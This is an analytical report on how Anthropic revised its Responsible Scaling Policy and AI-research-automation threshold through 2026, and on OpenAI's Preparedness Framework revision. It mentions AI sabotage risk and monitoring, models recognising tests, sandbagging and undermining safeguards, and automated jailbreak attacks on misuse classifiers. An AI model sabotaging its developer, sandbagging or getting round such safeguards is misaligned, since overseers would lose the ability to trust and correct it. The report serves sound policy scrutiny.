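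The promise had always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The second version had a much wider exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

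### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
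| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the worst routes to harm | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
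| Automated research | Complete projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and publish Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, the developer's own staff and the models themselves |

RAND, a research organisation, grades how well developers protect their model weights, and level 4 on its scale would protect them against theft by states. Anthropic's old policy committed it to this kind of security for its most dangerous future models. Anthropic now recommends this security to the industry but no longer promises to provide it on its own. The rewrite relaxed clauses that no model had yet triggered, and Anthropic kept every safeguard already in use. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and would lower them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors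 do more or if it has a clear lead.

GovAI also noticed that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which had been on a list of abilities to watch. Anthropic did not explain the removals. Dropping cyber operations looks poorly timed, since OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity about six months later. Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks in July 2026, though a separate company safety goal is to automate the investigation of such attacks.

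### Risk Reports

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Under the old rules, it had to show either that a model was below a threshold or that the matching safeguards were in place. Now it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, so it can go ahead even if it considers the risk high.

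If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that competitors already create most of the danger and its own models add little, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report in which this argument plays a major role. Other reports need approval only from the Chief Executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

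The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the format. Its chapter on misaligned models builds a case from eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic then lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public text omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their comments. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI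 safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. He conceded that the requirement should ideally apply earlier and said it didn't partly for lack of time. Anthropic had already voluntarily begun an outside review of its first report.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three scenarios in which it will do more. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold.

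- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.
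- **General upleveling.** A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the competitors have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it isn't in the lead and not every competitor is safe. The same is true if the third company's safeguards are excellent but Anthropic can't find that out. A single careless or secretive competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, but it makes the commitments weakest in the kind of race that worried Anthropic.

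Karnofsky thought the appendix signalled intentions and had fairly small benefits and drawbacks. He opposed a stronger rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that competitors were taking some precaution. He argued that companies know too little about one another's safeguards and unreleased models, and that such a rule could force a costly pause that nobody thought useful.

### The predictions that failed

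In 2023 Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. This plan required the crossing to be fairly obvious, but Anthropic now says that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, quick tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

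Anthropic had partly foreseen this in its October 2024 footnote on ruling out risks, but it hadn't changed its plans for persuading others, which depended on evidence that the danger was real. More than nine months after applying the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had also expected governments to help by the time models became really dangerous. Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. But it found that governments had moved slowly and their policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky wrote that this was not a recent discovery, so it can't explain why Anthropic changed its own policy in 2026 and not earlier.

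The prediction about security was the most clearly wrong. Anthropic quotes RAND, which judged that its own highest security level, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it always recognised that it might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone, but this is hard to reconcile with its 2025 statement that investment and planning would be enough. It could have defined the next safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

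Karnofsky's main reason for the rewrite was that the old design had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that it would amount to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed one. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

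He also thought the promise had stopped motivating people. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks was difficult but achievable, and departments across the company worked together to reach it. The next targets were so far off that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. If he is right, a promise to build a safeguard speeds up the work only when the safeguard is roughly within reach.

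Karnofsky, who would lead the promise's replacement, began pushing for the change in February 2025, after joining Anthropic full-time to work on the policy. The promise was in force for 29 months, and for the last twelve he thought it needed replacing. During those twelve months, Anthropic published its statement that the safeguards were achievable.

### Criticisms and replies

GovAI's main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would credibly signal danger and might push governments to act, whereas admitting a high risk in a report and justifying deployment anyway won't have the same effect. Jared Kaplan, quoted by Futurism, gave the company's view that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist and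 help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also argued that a company near the front of a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

These are predictions about how other people would react, and nobody had tested them when Anthropic made the change. GovAI was less troubled than some other critics because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Karnofsky accepted that pausing unilaterally might be right in some circumstances, but he didn't think he could define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a promise.

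Anthropic's alternative was to keep the promise and use the exception for competitors when the time came. GovAI thinks this would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky feared that staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow in the meantime, and that other developers would learn to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred a principled revision made early. A competitor could draw the same lesson from an early revision, but at least Anthropic made this one before a particular release depended on it.

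Zvi objects that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Karnofsky answers that nobody understands the risks well enough to write detailed rules that would make an unwilling company safe. He expects outsiders to compare the Risk Reports that companies produce, and hopes that good ones will put pressure on other companies. This is a reasonable defence of flexible technical standards. It is less convincing against GovAI's suggestions that Anthropic promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability, because neither promise would require much foresight.

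GovAI also argues that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay went further and accused him of shirking responsibility on regulation. Karnofsky was sad that governments had shown so little interest, but took the political situation as given. He thought one developer could do little alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made a similar point, suggesting that no company could slow down without regulators.

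### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it added that it remained free to pause development or deployment in cases the appendix didn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic correctly called this a clarification, since version 3.0 hadn't prevented it from pausing. The new sentence didn't restore Anthropic's earlier duty to pause under some conditions. At the end of November, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

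Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if the models are below the threshold that makes review compulsory. Anthropic also now needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. These changes partly answer Zvi, but reviews the trust requests may be private, and Anthropic doesn't have to follow the reviewers' advice.

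On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold applied to a model that could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one applies to a model that can replace scarce human expertise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this wording. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs design and use a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

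The revision extends the policy in one respect, because the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. But it probably also relaxes the policy, because a model can help a team significantly without being able to replace a leading specialist. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. The old wording was in the policy for 91 days, though Anthropic was still using it in its published safety goals in October.

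Until version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic promised to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The security concern is sensible, but the change relaxes oversight. Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and 200 people will be a shrinking share of them if the company keeps growing. The same revision also added a promise to disclose each redaction in the public version, and it allowed different outside reviewers to examine different sections, so no single reviewer has to see the whole argument.

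### The Roadmap as a short-range forecast

Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself openly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. The goals are easier to score than almost anything in the earlier policies because they have dates and, in some cases, a stated level of confidence. The table draws on the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

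| Goal | Date set (2026) | Target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Met; two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | None given | Met, according to an update of 8 July |
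| List the parts, costs and timelines of an extremely secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype to verify which weights produced an output | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | Moderate; high for some parts | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
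| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty participants | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals more or less as written. The two it was highly confident about were modest, since it only had to choose some projects and write a report. The two it was moderately confident about were harder, and it met one and partly missed the other. This is about what one would hope for from a careful forecaster, though seven goals are far too few to measure calibration. Anthropic also had much more control over these results than over its next model's capabilities.

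The jailbreak goal was the clearest success, met 87 days early. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding ways through. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, which the published comparison doesn't cover, and Anthropic itself judged the result.

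Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic kept it up to date and tested its models against it, but challenged its own methods less extensively than planned. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. That may be a good reason, but the goal had been to run the process, and Anthropic retired it without a replacement while reconsidering which alignment goals were useful.

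The missed deadline was for the secure research environment. Anthropic set the target on 2 April and on 5 May postponed it by four and a half months, saying it wanted to use the staff and resources for more urgent security work. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of them and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it had left out the physical security in the original plan. So Anthropic had to substantially revise a judgement about its own engineering after five months, even though it knew the work directly.

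Five goals remained open after the October update. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It can meet its January goal on the pace of AI development with a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. By 1 January 2027, it aims to investigate cyberattacks automatically and to keep central, AI-monitored records of all its critical development work. Its broadest security goal is a long list of improvements, and it hopes to achieve a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027.

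In the same document, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the broad security improvements are not among those it lists. If both dates are right, such systems could arrive several months before the security work is due.

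## Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research

If AI systems could do AI research, the other dangers in a company's safety framework might all arrive sooner than it had planned for. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 because it worried that progress could move faster than its ability to test for new risks, and that an AI able to do AI research might soon automate research in other fields too. It has reworded the threshold four times since. On 10 November 2026, just over two years after the first version, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the latest version.

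| In force from | What would cross the threshold | Days in force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | 167 | Combined abilities that need different safeguards |
| 31 March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute | 330 | Tests for the lower level stopped giving clear answers |
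| 24 February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress into one | 37 | Did not fully match what Anthropic had in mind |
| 2 April 2026 | Doubling the pace that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI | 97 | Could apply even if overall progress had not sped up |
| 8 July 2026 | Also doubling the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped much | latest (150 days old on 5 December 2026) | Depends on forecasts and on a disputed baseline |

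When Anthropic split the threshold in March 2025, it also gave more detail about the safeguards for each level. The main worry about an AI that can do a new recruit's job is that it could sabotage the company from inside. If an AI dramatically speeds up progress, a foreign state would also want to steal it.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite kept only the upper level. The company then changed the definition twice in under five months, and acknowledged in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the July edition also include an alternative test of whether the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic doesn't think its models are close to that, so the test that has mattered is the one based on the pace of progress.

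### The entry-level test stops working

To check whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic gave its models research tasks and asked its own staff how much the models helped them. By late 2025, both kinds of evidence had become hard to rely on.

The LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread, apparently about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report Anthropic publishes with a model). According to the thread, the model came close to the top score on all the AI research tests, and the heaviest users at Anthropic estimated their own speedup at a median of two times and a mean of over three. The thread's author suspected that these figures were inflated, but thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. Someone who replied didn't believe the figures, because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much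 AI speeds up their work.

The tests were nearly saturated, so Anthropic relied more on the survey to assess the next model, Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it concluded that this model was also below the threshold, though it found this increasingly difficult to show. In its first Risk Report that month, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

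METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey had too few respondents, and that its questions were too coarse and framed in a way that made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

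METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk afterwards, but it can't replace a company's test for deciding whether to release a model, since part of the reassurance comes from seeing nothing go wrong after release.

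Anthropic's other response was to write sabotage risk reports. It had tried the format in the summer of 2025 on Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of those models taking actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The report on Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026. METR (2026) read an unredacted version and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

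These reports let Anthropic avoid settling whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Whether the model met the threshold mattered less if the company could argue directly that internal sabotage was unlikely. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without first establishing that the model needed them.

Thirteen days after the date on the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic dropped the lower level from its policy. This left no threshold between ordinary research assistance and a dramatic acceleration, though Anthropic continued to cover sabotage as a separate danger in its Risk Reports. By April the policy included a remark that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. That seems right, but Anthropic still hadn't added one by July.

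### Why doubling the pace means 81 times

In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Two years of such growth compressed into one would compound to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Computing power depends on chips and data centres, which AI research can't quickly multiply. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress. So to double the overall pace through better algorithms alone, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

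If AI made every researcher twice as productive, algorithms might improve twice as fast, though that assumption is generous. They would then become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. Effective compute would grow by 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is one and a half normal years of progress (9^1.5 = 27) and still well short of the threshold.

The real effect may well be smaller, because research has bottlenecks. A researcher who writes code in half the time still has to wait for the experiment to run. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR considered people who spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up. If the coding is useless without the other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. Another commenter found that AI let people try product ideas faster, but that they came across good ideas about as often as before.

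The staff survey therefore couldn't settle the question even if everyone had answered accurately. A median twofold speedup among the heaviest users is compatible with a much smaller change in Anthropic's overall progress.

The same arithmetic explains the July 2026 revision. Suppose a chip shortage would limit the growth of effective compute to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI systems do enough of the research to bring it back to ninefold. Since 9 = 3 × 3, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without AI. Under the April wording, that could have crossed the threshold, even though progress is no faster than before the shortage.

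Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then improves AI even faster. The company argued that if the overall pace is constant, it may be most likely to stay constant. So the July wording requires a pace double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it could.

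This change was a relaxation by the definitions used here, because some situations that would have crossed the April threshold don't cross the July one. The reasoning is sensible if the slowdown lasts, but if it is temporary, the revised threshold may give very little warning. In the example, once chips are plentiful again, growth without AI's help returns to ninefold, and AI systems that still double the pace would raise it to 81-fold almost at once.

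### A factor just under two

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Tests of individual models could no longer show how close Anthropic was to the threshold, so attention turned to the company's overall rate of progress.

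Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the threshold changed. In it, the company estimated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in Anthropic's private report was just under the threshold of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

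METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it, so the two sides were fairly close. But the public wording hid how close the number was to the threshold, which readers needed to know.

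METR also spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. A threshold of two is well inside that range, so even an evaluator with unusually good access couldn't say firmly whether Anthropic had reached it.

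The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2.4 units in 2026. If AI contributed little in 2025, that year can serve as the baseline, and progress has to reach 3 units a year to cross the threshold. If AI already caused the speedup in 2025, the baseline is 1 unit, and the 2026 rate is enough. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, but thought that its models had since become a key reason why the faster pace continued.

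Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company with valuable trade secrets would want to withhold such information anyway. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and had a right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings.

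### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner traced the wording through three versions:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. It had not designated any current model as past the threshold.
- **2 November.** It added that it had in fact failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
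- **10 November.** It stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that this did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the prospectus, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold if it either observes a doubling or expects one.

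It makes sense to let expectations count, because a forecast can come early enough to be useful. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and by then the company may already have trained the model it needed to prepare for. Anthropic's admission of 2 November shows that this delay was a real problem.

It is also much harder to check. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of the redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is strange given that the company had spent two years defining the threshold. Anthropic did write that further reports would follow and that it was still assessing the data.

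### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold had little immediate effect. The policy did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models as a result, and the company was already carrying out its own plan for this level through its Roadmap and Risk Reports.

Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the stricter standard it recommends to the whole industry. But in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it is meeting that standard. This may be the policy's most useful requirement now, because Anthropic would have to describe any shortfall publicly.

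Other duties apply only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic named no model in its determination. If no model in the next Risk Report qualifies, outside review isn't automatic, no matter how much of the report Anthropic redacts.

One of the two commitments to delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But it applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other commitment lapses if even one competitor is careless or secretive.

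Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause training if a model crossed this threshold before the company had the required security. Anthropic withdrew that rule 259 days before the determination. At the time, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The company reached the threshold for the pace of research in less than nine months, at least by its own forecast.

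The old rule applied to models, so Anthropic might have argued that it wasn't yet in force. That argument would have been hard to sustain if the next model was expected to bring the acceleration.

### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei published an essay describing several delays, which some coverage confused. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January for its next generation of models, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead described a six-week delay to a model's release.

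Amodei said the company delayed training because it needed time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but he is convinced that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

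Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that block misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones. Of these measures, the waiting period most directly addresses the danger that motivated the threshold. Amodei presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

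The policy led to the determination by giving Anthropic a definition to apply and requiring it to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it had crossed the threshold. The policy did not require the disclosure in the prospectus. It also did not require the delay to pretraining, because neither of the scenarios that create a duty to delay clearly applied. Since April, however, the policy has said that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and the delay seems to be such a pause. Anthropic's stated reasons for it, security and alignment, are also what the old rule was meant to protect. But the old rule would have given outsiders a standard for when training could resume, whereas now Anthropic decides when it is satisfied.

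The release pause is more closely connected to the policy, because Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the original ones. But the standard Amodei described, which the company believes more capable models need, may go beyond that promise.

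## OpenAI's first revision: persuasion and two risk levels dropped

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once, changing almost every part of it. The first version, which OpenAI called a beta, was in force from 18 December 2023 until version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025.

In the beta, OpenAI planned to rate its models on four levels in each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In persuasion, a model was Low if its writing was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and Medium if it matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed. A High model would be as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country, and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

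A scorecard would show two ratings for each category. The "pre-mitigation" rating covered what the model could do without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for misuse. The "post-mitigation" rating came from the same tests with safeguards on. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation ratings were all Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all High or lower. So OpenAI could release a model rated High in biology without safeguards if safeguards lowered that rating to Medium. OpenAI would test models throughout training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

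Zvi (2023), in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wrote that the beta exceeded his expectations, though he thought its Critical thresholds were too high.

### The promise to forecast

The beta's limits applied both when tests showed that a model had reached a risk level and when OpenAI forecast that it would. OpenAI's Preparedness team would study how dangerous abilities grow with scale and report monthly to the company's leaders and board. In one hypothetical example, the team finds a better prompting technique and projects that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards.

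A forecast like that would be easy to score because it names a category, a level and a date. But OpenAI promised only an internal roadmap and internal reports, and doesn't seem to have published any of them. OpenAI (2025) still listed forecasting among the team's tasks in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI also published a study of GPT-4 whose title refers to an "early warning system" for biological threats, but it measured how much an existing model helped people and did not predict what later models would do. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many forecasts the team made or whether they were accurate.

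Forecasting has a much smaller role in version 2. OpenAI can still use forecasts to decide which models to test during development, but it dropped the roadmap and the monthly reports, and it doesn't explain why in its changelog. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found version 2 better overall but considered the beta stronger on this point. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains.

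### Two levels instead of four

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part in its work, which is mostly true. A model could be released at either level, and by 2025 any good model was likely to be Medium or higher in at least one category.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi argues that the lower levels still helped people think about how dangerous a model was. He had used them to rate GPT-4-Turbo, with scores such as 2.1 for cybersecurity on a scale where High was 3. They also gave the public a rough record of progress. If models move from Low to Medium in a year, readers have some reason to ask when they will reach High, but readers learn very little from two successive results of "below High". OpenAI can still publish its test scores, which are more precise than a level, but readers have to work out how close the model is to being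 dangerous. Dropping the levels reduced what outsiders could check, although it didn't loosen any rule about releases.

OpenAI made a more important change to the release rule. Release now depends on whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, rather than on whether the model scores Medium with safeguards in place. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It called its old method of rerunning the capability tests on the model with safeguards "flawed". AI Lab Watch agreed, because a safeguard may work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question but fail against someone who knows a jailbreak. Version 2 requires OpenAI to identify the ways harm could happen and test the safeguards against each one.

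The new standard's weakness is the word "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance is enough, so the standard would sound equally appropriate at any level of danger. The old standard was no more precise in practice, since OpenAI also decided what counted as Medium, but readers could at least compare a Medium rating with a published description.

Version 2 also extended the framework to misaligned models used inside the company, a danger the beta had covered in one sentence. A model rated High in cybersecurity now needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Zvi found it odd that High ratings in biology and self-improvement don't clearly trigger the same requirement.

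### What OpenAI decided to track

In the beta, OpenAI had described its categories as the smallest set of tripwires that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envisage. Version 2 has explicit criteria instead. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, with an identifiable route from the model to the harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm;
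- severe;
- "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could put it right after it began.

Three Tracked Categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five other capabilities into Research Categories: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these five but sets no High or Critical threshold.

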